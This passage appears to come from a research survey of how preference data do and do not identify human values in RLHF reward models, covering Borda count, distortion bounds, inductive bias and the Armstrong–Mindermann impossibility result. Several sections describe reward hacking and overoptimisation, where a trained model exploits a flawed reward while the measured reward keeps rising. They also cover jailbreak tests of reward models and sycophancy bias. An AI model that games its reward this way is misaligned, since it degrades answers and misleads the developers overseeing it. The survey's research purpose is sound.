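The Borda count also depends on which alternatives people see. In another of their examples, half the population gives three answers utilities of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average utility. It also has the highest Borda count if the third answer makes up 2 percent of the alternatives and the other two are equally common. If the third answer's share rises to 4 percent, the first answer has a higher Borda count than the second, although nobody's preferences have changed.

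To find out how common this is, Shirali and colleagues estimated how much different groups of respondents valued each option in 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared as an alternative could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions, and the top option for 136. These figures depend on the estimates because the respondents had not compared pairs of options.

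Borda count can also give people a reason to lie. Someone who likes A best, then B, then C can help A by claiming to prefer C to B, since this lowers B's share of wins.

Disagreement between people is only one source of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects choices but is missing from the data. For example, the HH-RLHF data set combines comparisons of how helpful answers are with comparisons of how harmless they are. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52 percent of these prompts, compared with 4 percent for a model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons and 25 percent for a model trained on both.

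They then trained a model on both kinds of comparison to estimate a distribution of scores for each answer, and judged each answer by the low end of its distribution. This reduced the figure to 13 percent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 percent.

### How much average utility can be lost?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the possible loss in average utility. It assumes that each person's utility for each answer lies between 0 and 1, and that people choose by the logistic rule with reliability β. A method's *distortion* is the highest average utility of any answer divided by the average utility of what the method picks, in the population where this ratio is largest. A perfect method would have a distortion of 1.

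If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

ρ = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5.0 for β = 10. Distortion can be low when people choose almost at random, because the relevant part of the logistic curve is then nearly straight.

The proof uses a population that splits evenly between every pair of answers. With β = 5, for instance, suppose 9.2 percent of people give one special answer a utility of 1 and all others 0. The remaining 90.8 percent give the special answer 0 and all others 0.04. The special answer has an average utility of 0.092, compared with 0.036 for each of the others. But because every comparison still splits evenly, the data do not show which answer is special. With a thousand answers, no method can do better than picking at random, which will almost always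 miss the best one.

The table compares two training methods with this limit. *Nash learning from human feedback* looks for a policy whose answers people prefer to those of any rival policy at least half the time. Standard training here means either fitting a reward model and maximising its scores or using direct preference optimization.

| Method | Distortion if the policy can change freely | Distortion if the policy must stay close to an existing model |
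|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | ρ | ρ |
| Standard training | At most ρ², and at least about β when β is large | Can grow exponentially with β, or without limit for some ways of choosing pairs |

Standard training can do so badly in the last column because its scores may be least accurate for the answers the policy has to choose between. Suppose people nearly always compare answers A and B with a third answer, C, rather than with each other. The scores will mainly fit the comparisons with C, and may put B above A even if A has a much higher average utility. If they do, and the existing model almost never gives C, a policy that must stay close to that model can only choose between A and B, and will choose B.

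These are worst cases, and the loss may be smaller in practice. We can rescale the 70:30 example by dividing all utilities by 4, setting β to 4 and giving each person's less preferred answer a utility of 0. Choosing A then gives an average utility of 0.175, while choosing B gives 0.3. The ratio is 1.7, below the limit of 2.07 for β = 4.

### Is average utility the right aim?

Anonymous comparisons are enough to find the answer with the highest Borda count. All the negative results above use average utility as the standard. Gölz and colleagues consider high average utility a minimal requirement for serving a diverse population. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat it as a natural benchmark, but warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

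Shirali and colleagues argue for combining people's utilities in a weighted sum. Comparisons between answers leave an unknown constant in each person's utilities, so a rule such as "choose the answer that is best for the worst-off person" may give different results depending on those constants. They prove that, under some technical assumptions, the only rule that avoids this problem is a weighted sum, apart from an added constant. Equal weights are the natural choice, although Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that a policymaker may want to give more weight to disadvantaged people.

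*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) instead minimises the largest regret of any group, where a group's regret is how far the policy falls short of the best policy for that group. The unknown constants cancel here too, because regret is a difference in utility. In the 70:30 example, the Borda count favours always giving answer A, and average utility favours always giving B. Giving A one time in five minimises the maximum regret, leaving each group 0.8 short of its best outcome.

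Average utility and regret both require comparing the strength of different people's preferences. But as with demonstrations, choices alone do not show whether someone chooses an option consistently because they strongly prefer it or because they rarely make mistakes. Even with unlimited data about every individual, we could therefore infer average utility only if we assumed that everyone is equally reliable or knew how their reliability differs.

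### What a forced choice hides

Saravanan and colleagues ask what pooled votes reveal without assuming utilities or the logistic rule. For a given pair of answers, a person may prefer the first (+1), prefer the second (−1), or have no strict preference (0). The last category includes ties, refusals and answers the person cannot compare. Let a be the probability that a particular person has no strict preference, and let m be the probability of +1 minus the probability of −1. Three quantities then describe the population:

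- μ, the average of m, is the average direction of preference.
- τ, the variance of m between people, measures lasting disagreement.
- α, the average of a, is the share of responses with no strict preference.

If the form forces a choice, they assume that people with no strict preference toss a fair coin. The share of votes for the first answer is then (1 + μ)/2. Unlimited votes determine μ but narrow down the other two only to the region

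0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ| and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

The limits hold because each person's m satisfies |m| ≤ 1 − a. Averaging over people gives |μ| ≤ 1 − α. Since m lies between −1 and 1, we also have m² ≤ |m| ≤ 1 − a. The average of m² is μ² + τ, so μ² + τ ≤ 1 − α. Saravanan and colleagues also prove that every point in this region corresponds to some possible population.

If 70 percent of votes go to the first answer, for example, μ is 0.4, and α could be anything from 0 to 0.6. Everyone might have a strict preference, with 70 percent always choosing the first answer and 30 percent the second. Or 40 percent might always choose the first answer while the other 60 percent have no preference and toss a coin.

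With an even split, μ is 0. The table shows how the first section's three explanations of such a split differ.

| Population | τ | α | Same person gives the same answer twice | Abstains if possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference varies at random | 0 | 0 | 50% of the time | Never |
| Half firmly prefer each answer | 1 | 0 | Always | Never |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% of the time | Always |

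### Repeated questions and abstentions

Asking the same person the same question twice reveals τ. If we code the two answers as +1 or −1, the argument has three steps:

1. For a given person, each answer has an average of m. If the two answers are otherwise independent, their product has an average of m².
2. Across the population, the average product is therefore the average of m², which equals μ² + τ.
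3. The ordinary votes reveal μ, so subtracting μ² leaves τ.

Equivalently, τ is twice the gap between how often two different people disagree and how often people disagree with their own earlier answer. If answers split 70:30, two different people disagree 42 percent of the time. If people contradict themselves 12 percent of the time, τ is 2 × (0.42 − 0.12) = 0.6. The region above then limits α to at most 0.24, but repeated questions cannot determine it exactly, because people whose preferences vary at random contradict themselves as often as people who have no preferences.

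If people can abstain, the share who do is α. The share choosing the first answer minus the share choosing the second still gives μ. But abstentions do not reveal τ, because neither people whose preferences vary at random nor people with firm but opposite preferences ever abstain. Determining all three quantities requires both kinds of data.

These results depend on how people respond. If they remember their first answer and repeat it, random variation will look like firm disagreement. If they abstain to save effort, α will be too high. Even the estimate of μ can be wrong if people with no preference don't choose at random. Suppose 20 percent have no preference and always tick the first answer, while everyone else is evenly divided. The first answer will get 60 percent of the votes, even though people don't prefer it on average.

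Lasting disagreement may come from different values or from different readings of the instructions, and α does not distinguish a tie from a refusal.

Saravanan and colleagues also work out how much data a developer needs to choose the right response for each of Q questions. The developer asks again if α is above some threshold. Otherwise, the developer personalises the answers if τ is above a threshold, and averages out the noise if it is not. Let Γ be the smallest distance between any true value of α or τ and its threshold. To get every response right with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have, for each question,

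- 128 ln(6Q/δ) / Γ² ordinary votes,
- 32 ln(6Q/δ) / Γ² repeated pairs, and
- 2 ln(6Q/δ) / Γ² answers with the option to abstain.

For one question with Γ = 0.13 and δ = 0.05, that comes to about 36,300 votes, 9,100 repeated pairs and 570 answers with the option to abstain. The theory treats each question separately, so data on one question do not reduce the number needed for another.

These guarantees are cautious, and simulations with the same Γ needed much less data. For each question, the researchers generated 512 ordinary votes and between 2 and 64 observations of each of the other two kinds. With ordinary votes alone, the choice of response was hardly better than chance. Adding only repeated pairs or only abstentions left two of the three responses hard to tell apart, while adding both made the choice reliable. The synthetic data came from populations that satisfied the assumptions,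 so the simulations do not test whether real people behave this way.

### From repeated answers to average utility

Even when two answers from each person reveal the amount of lasting disagreement, they may not reveal average utility. In the 70:30 example, people give the same answer twice 71.4 percent of the time. That percentage is the same if half the population prefers A by 1.69 and the other half prefers B by 1.45. The pooled probability of choosing A is 0.517 in both populations, so each combination of two answers is as common in one population as in the other. But average utility favours B by 0.5 in the first population and A by 0.12 in the second. We need more than two answers from each person to tell such populations apart.

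Shirali and colleagues therefore use pairs of answers from the same person only to make an approximate correction. They estimate how much preferences vary and adjust direct preference optimization accordingly. In a small simulation, the correction brought the trained policy closer to the one with the highest average reward.

With more information about people, they can find the best policy exactly. Suppose a panel represents the 70:30 population with seven people from the majority and three from the minority. If the developer keeps only unanimous decisions, the odds that the panel chose A are

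e^(7 × 1 − 3 × 4) = e^(−5),

or about 1 to 148. This works because multiplying the odds of independent logistic choices adds up the utility differences. The logarithm of the odds, divided by ten, is exactly the average difference of −0.5.

However, this panel would be unanimous in only about one in 10,000 comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of people, a method that trains the policy directly on such panel data can always converge to the best policy only if it discards the comparisons on which the panel disagrees. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging their scores avoids discarding this data, but the developer has to know which type each person belongs to.

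### Choosing among three answers

Asking people to choose among three answers can reveal more about how they differ than asking them to choose between two. Chidambaram and colleagues assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, with different weights for different people. Suppose half the population gives formality a weight of 2 and the other half gives it −2. If someone in the first half chooses the more formal of two answers with probability p, someone in the second half chooses it with probability 1 − p. The pooled choices therefore split evenly for every pair, just as they would if nobody cared about formality.

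If people choose among three answers with formality scores of −1, 0 and 1, and nobody cares about formality, each answer gets a third of the choices. In the divided population, the extreme answers get 44.1 percent each and the middle one gets 11.7 percent. A 2012 theorem by Jeremy Fox and other economists shows that, under certain conditions, one choice per person from infinitely many people identifies the whole distribution of weights. The theorem assumes that people follow the logistic rule, that extreme weights are sufficiently rare, and that the features vary in all directions, including by very small amounts. It also assumes that the answers people see are unrelated to their weights.

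In the weighted-sum model, pairs are enough to find average utility. For example, let A and B differ by one unit of a single feature, with a weight of 1 for the majority and −4 for the minority. If two other answers differ by only a tenth of a unit, 48.8 percent of people will choose the one with more of the feature. The small majority for the one with less correctly suggests that the average weight is negative, because the logistic curve is almost straight for small differences. Finding the average this way does not contradict the impossibility result of Shirali and colleagues, which allows utilities to vary arbitrarily from one answer to another. However, pairs cannot reveal how the population is divided in the weighted-sum model, which a developer would need to know to personalise answers.

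One person's choices between many different pairs would also reveal that person's weights. But for a reward model with 4,096 features, each person would have to judge at least 4,096 suitably different pairs, and judge each pair enough times to estimate its choice probability.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-way choices on simulated people, each with one of three personalities, two of which had exactly opposite preferences. Each person made only one choice. The training method alternated between estimating which group each person belonged to and training a separate language model for each group. Compared with choices between two options, three-way choices raised accuracy for the two opposite groups from 51.5 and 55.0 percent to 58.4 percent for both, but lowered it from 65.1 to 63.4 percent for the third group. With a large data set that recorded everyone's group, accuracy was 76.0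 and 77.3 percent for the opposite groups and 71.0 percent for the third. Even when three-way choices identify the groups in principle, it may take a lot of data to learn what each group wants.

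## What do trained models learn when the data leave the value open?

When several value structures fit the data equally well, an analyst can list them all, but a trained model ends up with only one. For example, the scores a reward model learns also depend on things such as its architecture, its earlier training, and the *optimiser*, the procedure that adjusts its weights. Machine-learning researchers call a learner's tendency to favour some equally well-fitting solutions over others its *inductive bias*.

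In the hotel example, where quiet and space always went together, we can calculate this bias exactly. Suppose we fit the two weights by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that makes the recorded choices more probable. The size of each nudge is proportional to the difference between the two rooms in that feature. Since the rooms differ by one unit in both features, both weights change by the same amount, and training ends when they add up to 3. Small changes to the set-up lead to very different weights:

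| Set-up | Weight on quiet | Weight on space | Chance of taking a quieter but smaller room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weights start at zero | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| Earlier training left a weight of 2 on quiet | 2.5 | 0.5 | 88% |
| The model measures space in units a tenth as large | 0.03 | 2.97 | 5% |
| The same small units, with an optimiser that always changes both weights equally | 0.27 | 2.73 | 8% |

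(The weights on space are per original unit.) All four models predict the recorded choices equally well.

Real reward models usually start from a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examines reward models built on two families of language models, Llama and Gemma, and trained on the same comparisons. In one test, the models scored one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. The two families differed in how they scored words related to agency, such as independence and achievement, relative to words related to communion, or connection with other people.

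The gap shrank with more comparisons, so part of it came from a lack of data. But reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from those built on the other two after 100,000 comparisons. A type of reward model designed to preserve more of the original language model showed a large gap between Llama and Gemma even after more than 630,000 comparisons. It is unclear whether more comparisons would eventually close these gaps or whether such data contain too little information about the values in question.

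### The Deep Value Benchmark

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of bias directly. It gives the example of a patient who always chooses doctors who take the time to explain treatments, all of whom happen to specialise in family medicine. An assistant could conclude that the patient wants to make informed decisions or wants family doctors, and only the first conclusion would lead it to recommend a surgeon who explains things well.

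The benchmark creates such coincidences on purpose. Each test combines two *deep values*, such as avoiding harm and correcting past errors, with two *shallow preferences*, such as liking AI agents that adapt to the user or agents that don't. In every example, a fictional user chooses an agent that avoids harm and adapts over one that corrects errors and doesn't adapt. The test question then swaps the shallow features, and the model has to predict whether the user would choose an agent that avoids harm but doesn't adapt or one that corrects errors and adapts. The *deep value generalisation rate* is the share of questions for which the model picks the option with the user's deep value, and guessing would give a rate of 0.5.

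The deep values were six moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross and five social values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The researchers had a language model suggest candidates for the shallow preferences and kept 20 that people rated as shallow, relevant in many situations and not clearly better one way or the other. They then created 400 combinations of values, preferences and settings, such as healthcare or finance. Each prompt contained 5, 20 or 40 examples and one test question. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta received 12,000 prompts each, and together they produced 104,725 usable answers.

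The average rate was 0.30, and every model's rate was below 0.5. In a later set of runs with the same prompt, the rates ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models did no better overall. The smaller model had the higher rate in three of five comparisons between models from the same family, and the average difference was only 0.07. On average, two models gave the same answer 74 percent of the time, compared with about 58 percent if their answers had been unrelated. The models therefore seem to share much of their bias.

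The number of examples made almost no difference. The rate was 0.31 with 5 examples, 0.30 with 20, and 0.30 with 40. An identification problem should produce this pattern, because each new example links the same value to the same surface feature.

For the same reason, 0.30 describes the models' inductive bias, not their accuracy. The examples fit a user who wants to avoid harm and a user who likes adaptive agents equally well, and for the second user, the same predictions would be right 70 percent of the time. The benchmark defines the deep value as the right answer, but the fictional user has no values beyond those examples, so the results can't show that the models misunderstood anyone's values. To test that, researchers would have to offer real people the separated options and compare their choices with the models' predictions.

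Follow-up experiments suggest that bias is not the only cause of the low rates. Explicit instructions to generalise the deep value should have settled which kind of feature mattered, but they raised the average only to 0.33. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 0.25, apparently because their reasoning often focused on the surface features. The models could match values accurately when told which ones the options represented, so they may struggle to recognise which value a series of choices has in common. The rate also varied by value. It was 0.51 for tradition and 0.42 for universalism, but well below the average for others.

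People took part in three validation studies:

- They rated whether features were deep or shallow. Leaving out neutral ratings, they agreed with the researchers about 90 percent of the time for the features in the final selection.
- Knowing which value a user preferred, they predicted that the user would choose the matching option in 91 percent of 200 trials.
- Knowing which combinations of value and preference two options represented, they correctly told them apart in 98 percent of 210 trials.

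These studies confirm that the options express the intended values. But none of them asked people to infer a value from the ambiguous examples, so we don't know whether people would score higher than 0.30 on the models' task.

Ashkinaze and colleagues describe the perfect link between values and surface features as a worst case. They also note that the models received examples only in a prompt, while developers train reward models on far larger data sets. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, and there appear to be no published replications or results for 2026 models.

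### Optimising a learned reward

Surface features usually correlate only partly with quality in real comparisons, but reward models still learn to rely on them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured this in five high-quality reward models and found persistent problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy, the tendency to reward agreement with the user. They also found biases related to answer order and to the writing styles of particular language models.

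Such a bias may have little effect on how well a reward model predicts people's choices, but it can matter much more once a developer trains a language model to produce answers with high scores. Developers usually maximise the average score minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, which penalises large changes. The trained model then gives an answer z with probability proportional to

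π₀(z) × e^(r(z)/λ),

where π₀(z) is its original probability and r(z) its score. The smaller λ is, the more strongly training favours high scores.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a prompt. The learned reward is 0.6 times the true probability that an answer is acceptable plus 0.4 times a score for an irrelevant surface feature.

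| Answer | Share before training | True acceptability | Surface score | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

If we draw pairs of different answers from the original model, this reward function ranks 92 percent of them correctly, because most pairs consist of A and B. But C, the worst answer, has the highest reward. Gans shows that average acceptability falls from 0.743 towards 0.4 as λ approaches zero. The formula also gives the values in between:

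| λ | Share of answer C | Average learned reward | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.04 | 6% | 0.617 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| 0.002 | 99.9% | 0.640 | 0.401 |

At first, training mainly replaces B with A, and the answers improve. Stronger optimisation then replaces A with C, and the answers get worse. The learned reward rises throughout, so a developer who monitors only the reward would not notice the decline. Researchers call this pattern *reward overoptimisation* or reward hacking.

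It can also happen without further training, if a developer generates many answers and shows the user only the one with the highest score. With 100 answers from the original model, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one is C, in which case the user sees C.

### Why more comparisons may not help

Liu and colleagues distinguish a reward model's average error on recorded comparisons from its error on the answers that optimisation selects. Optimisation tends to select answers whose scores are too high, and these may have been rare or absent in the original data. Whether more data would help depends on why the scores are too high.

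Suppose first that C's score is too high by chance, an ordinary estimation error that arose because few people compared C with anything. Collecting 100,000 comparisons between the original model's answers instead of 1,000 would raise the number that pair C with A or B from about 39 to about 3,900, which would typically reduce the error to a tenth of its size.

In Gans's example, however, the preference data themselves favor the surface feature. More comparisons of the same kind would only increase the reward model's confidence in C's high score.

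An answer can also be so rare that nobody has ever judged it. If the original model gives an answer with probability one in a million, that answer has about a 2 percent chance of appearing in 10,000 comparisons. If it doesn't appear, its score depends entirely on how the reward model generalises from other answers. Suppose that score is 0.2 higher than every other answer's and λ is 0.01. Training then multiplies the odds of giving this answer by e^20, or about 485 million, so the trained model will give it almost every time.

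This answer's score is identified in principle if the reward model can represent it, because people would eventually see the answer. But the answer would appear only 100 times in about 50 million comparisons. If people instead compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, it would appear in nearly every pair. The developer can only collect these more useful comparisons after optimisation has revealed which answers matter.

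Liu and colleagues discuss two ways to make optimisation safer without such data. One is to average the scores of several reward models, so the errors of any single model matter less. The other is to subtract a larger penalty from scores that are more uncertain. Both could fail if the reward models share an inductive bias. For example, several models that start from the same language model and learn from the same comparisons might all give an unfamiliar answer the same wrong score, and their agreement would make that score look certain.

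Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, instead look for answers unlike those the language model gave before optimisation. Across four language models and 15 data sets, they found that answers that exploited the reward model were clear outliers in the reward model's internal representation. They therefore penalise answers according to their distance from the original ones. Like the cautious robot in Lavaland, a model trained this way may also avoid good answers that are unfamiliar.

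### Building in an assumption

Another approach is to make the reward model rely less on surface features by changing its inductive bias. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, divide a reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts. The first is supposed to contain the causes of people's preferences, and the second everything else, such as length or flattery. Only the first part can affect the score. Another predictor is trained to infer people's choices from the second part, while the reward model is trained to make this impossible. A penalty also limits how much information goes into either part.

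The identifying assumption is that the true reward doesn't depend on the features in the second part. To test the method, the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 percent of the preferred answers in the training data and 20 percent of the rejected ones. In the test data, they added it equally often to both. The accuracy of a standard reward model fell to 59.2 percent, 11.4 percentage points lower than with training on the original data. With the causal method, accuracy fell by 1.7 points, to 70.6 percent.

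More data would not have solved the standard model's problem. When only one of two training answers has the added phrase, the phrase multiplies the odds that this is the preferred answer by

(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.2) = 16.

With unlimited data, a standard reward model would learn to give the phrase a bonus of log 16, or about 2.77. We know this is a mistake only because the researchers added the phrase after people had made their choices. If people had liked the phrase, the training data could have looked the same, and it would have been wrong to ignore the phrase. Since the phrase helps predict the training choices, the causal method's resistance to it must come from the constraints the researchers built in.

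Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, assume that rewards are *sparse*, meaning that only a few factors matter, and that no factor can lower the score. Their model scores an answer by multiplying each factor's strength in the answer by that factor's general importance, then adding the results. They start by expecting most of these numbers to be close to zero.

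They tested this on pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.488 for a standard reward model and 0.123 for theirs. Accuracy on the whole benchmark, which also includes easier pairs, rose from 57.3 to 60.4 percent.

In the hotel example, assuming that neither quiet nor space can lower a room's utility rules out weights of (10, −7), but every split of 3 between two non-negative weights still fits. Preferring as few non-zero weights as possible narrows these to (3, 0) and (0, 3), without favouring either. Sparsity therefore removes a surface feature only if the model can explain people's choices more simply without it. A sparse model may keep length, because length is a single feature while quality may consist of many. Duan and colleagues' model allows only positive effects, but it learns the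 factors itself, so it could still penalise length by treating brevity as a factor.

Miao and colleagues' reward model relies on a related assumption, that whatever matters to people is also what predicts their choices most compactly. It keeps information that helps to predict choices and discards as much other information as possible. When Yang and colleagues compared it with their own method, its accuracy fell by only 4.0 points in the experiment with the added phrase. But in mathematics, it led to severe overoptimisation. It ranked 66.1 percent of pairs of solutions correctly, close to the standard reward model's 67.9 percent. A language model solved 66.9 percent of the test problems before training with either reward model, 67.8 percent after training with the standard one, and only 48.0 percent after training with Miao and colleagues' model.

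## Can values be separated from mistakes and false beliefs?

So far, the learner has usually known how people turn values into choices and has only had to work out the values. With real people, both are unknown. Suppose someone stays up watching videos every night. They may value the videos more than sleep, value sleep more but lack self-control, or wrongly believe that five hours of sleep are enough. The behaviour is the same in all three cases, but the best way to help differs.

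Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, biases and errors. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with an observed policy π if

p(R) = π.

They assume that the observer already knows what the person does in every state, so further observation can't help to choose between compatible pairs.

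### Every reward function fits

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner maps the reward function to π. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is.

Suppose that each night the person either watches or sleeps, and that each action has a reward of 0 or 1. There are then four possible reward functions. A planner assigns an action to each reward function, so there are 2⁴ = 16 planners. For any given reward function, eight of the 16 planners lead to watching. An observer who considers all planners equally likely will therefore expect the person to watch with probability one half under every reward function, and so learns nothing about the rewards from seeing the person watch.

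Observing behaviour in new environments doesn't separate values from mistakes either. It helped in Amin and Singh's example of a mouse in a series of mazes only because they assumed that the mouse behaves optimally. If the planner is unknown, a record of behaviour in a thousand mazes is just a longer policy, and every reward function still fits it under some planner.

An assistant that acts for such a person may do very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, the shortfall from the best possible total reward. Let D be the largest regret that any policy can have under any reward function. Then every policy the assistant might follow has a regret of at least D/2 under some reward function.

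If the best policy under a reward function R beats some bad policy by D, then under −R, where every reward has the opposite sign, the bad policy beats it by D. Any policy's regrets under R and −R therefore add up to at least D, so at least one of them is D/2 or more. With rewards between −1 and 1, for example, the worst possible regret is 2 per night. An assistant that always turns the videos off, or always leaves them on, risks the full 2. Tossing a coin each night limits the expected regret to 1, and no assistant can guarantee less.

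### Three explanations for any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann give three *degenerate* explanations, which fit any policy but give no information about the person. The table applies them to the person who always watches videos, with a more plausible explanation in the last row.

| Planner | Reward for watching | Reward for sleeping |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: leads to watching whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |
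| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 |
| Overrates watching by 1, then takes the action that seems better | 0.3 | 1 |

Under the first explanation, nothing the assistant does matters. Under the second, the person is perfectly rational and should have more videos. Under the third, the person always does the worst thing. This happens to imply that they should sleep, but it would also imply that someone who always steps out of the way of cars should be hit.

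The plausible explanation can also be reversed. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of every reward and then does what p would do. The two reversals cancel out, so −p with rewards −R produces the same behaviour as p with rewards R. In the last row, the person might therefore have rewards of −0.3 for watching and −1 for sleeping.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not exclude them

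Scientists constantly choose between theories that fit the same data, often by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length K of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the object. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any compatible pair already contains the policy, because a short program can apply the planner to the reward function. So K(π) is at most slightly larger than K(p, R).
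2. Short programs can also turn the policy into each degenerate pair. For the indifferent planner, the program ignores the rewards and returns π. For the greedy planner, it gives a reward of 1 to whatever action π takes and 0 to every other action.
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair, whatever that is.

For example, if a chess player looks three moves ahead, the shortest description of their moves may well be a program that searches three moves ahead for a win. It seems natural to treat the search as the planner and winning as the reward. We can also add a line that makes the program ignore any reward function it receives, which turns it into an indifferent planner. The aim of winning is then part of the planner. In a blog post on the same result, Armstrong describes this as complexity shifting between the planner and the reward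 function without increasing the total.

The size of "slightly" depends on the programming language. For example, a language could represent the plausible explanation with the single character 0 and make all other explanations extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only "reasonable" languages, in which these conversions add at most a small number of bits, c. Defining a reasonable language is an old open problem, so the result is only semi-formal, but the three steps are a proof once one accepts a language and a value of c.

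The proof alone doesn't show that simplicity favours a degenerate explanation. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability. If a degenerate pair were 500 bits longer than the plausible one, the plausible one would be 2⁵⁰⁰ times as likely. Armstrong and Mindermann also need the plausible explanation to contain a lot of information that isn't in the policy. If the plausible explanation were 10,000 bits longer than the policy, and the degenerate pair only 500 bits longer, the degenerate pair would be 2⁹⁵⁰⁰ times as likely.

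They state this part as a conjecture, because nobody has formally defined a plausible explanation, and such a definition would probably solve much of the problem. As support, they cite evidence that judging rationality is complicated. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to specify the size of every such bias. People also disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and participants in another study sometimes changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. If an explanation of behaviour depends on who is judging it, it must contain information about the judge as well as the person.

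This evidence is suggestive, but the chess player example shows that the conjecture doesn't hold for every agent. In that example, the natural explanation may be as simple as the degenerate ones.

Even without the conjecture, neither the original explanation nor its mirror image can be much simpler than the other, since the two sign reversals add a few bits at most and repeating them restores the original. If the reversals took 20 bits, a simplicity prior could favour one explanation by a factor of up to about a million. It might not favour the right one, because a program that minimises a cost function can be just as short as one that maximises a reward function.

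Armstrong and Mindermann show that penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't solve the problem, at least if planners can read the program that computes the rewards. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but a planner that is indifferent in half of the states and greedy in the other half could get around this requirement. In an introduction to Armstrong's post, Rohin Shah points out that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to the methods machine-learning researchers use to favour simple models, although he thinks these would probably fail too.

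### Different beliefs, different values

Even a fully rational person's choices may not separate values from beliefs. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Given the cards she can see, only one of the 990 hands Bob might hold would beat hers, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and expect to win, or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and expect his hand to be better.

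Let q be the probability that Alice gives to winning and w the value she places on it, with w negative if she would rather lose. If folding counts as zero, calling is worth

wq − w(1 − q) = w(2q − 1).

This is 0.8 when w = 1 and q = 0.9, when w = −1 and q = 0.1, and when w = 2 and q = 0.7. Her choice depends only on the product. Under the logistic rule, the probability of each choice also depends only on the product, so her mistakes would not help us tell these cases apart.

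The same thing happens whenever people maximise expected utility and their utilities can depend on which state of the world occurs. An option a is then worth

Σ q(s) u(a, s),

where q(s) is the probability the person gives to state s. If we double q(s) for one state and halve all the utilities in that state, the product stays the same. A homeowner who buys flood insurance may think that a flood has a 1 percent chance, or may think that it has a 2 percent chance and care half as much about money after a flood. (The utilities for years without a flood also need a tiny adjustment, because their total probability falls from 99 to 98 percent.)

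When actions have later consequences, there are many more beliefs to infer. Rawat and Rust compare the number of unknowns with the number of independent probabilities in a policy. With ten states and three actions, a policy has 20 independent probabilities, while the unknowns are 30 rewards, 270 probabilities that the person assigns to the next state, and a discount factor. Economists usually remove most of these unknowns by assuming *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption.

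If we know someone's values, we can also infer their beliefs from their behavior. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumes a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. The researchers used this assumption, along with some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, to infer how the players thought serve direction affected their chances. This works because hardly anyone doubts that professionals want to win, which is much less obvious for Alice.

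People can also be uncertain about their own values. Suppose one person thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a fish's suffering matters as much as a bird's and a 50 percent chance that it doesn't matter at all, while another is sure that it matters half as much. If both maximise expected value, they will make the same choices about what to eat. But the first person would want to change their diet if they became convinced that fish matter as much as birds. The two may therefore choose differently when offered a chance to find out more, because only the first has a reason to take it.

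### Slightly wrong behavioural models

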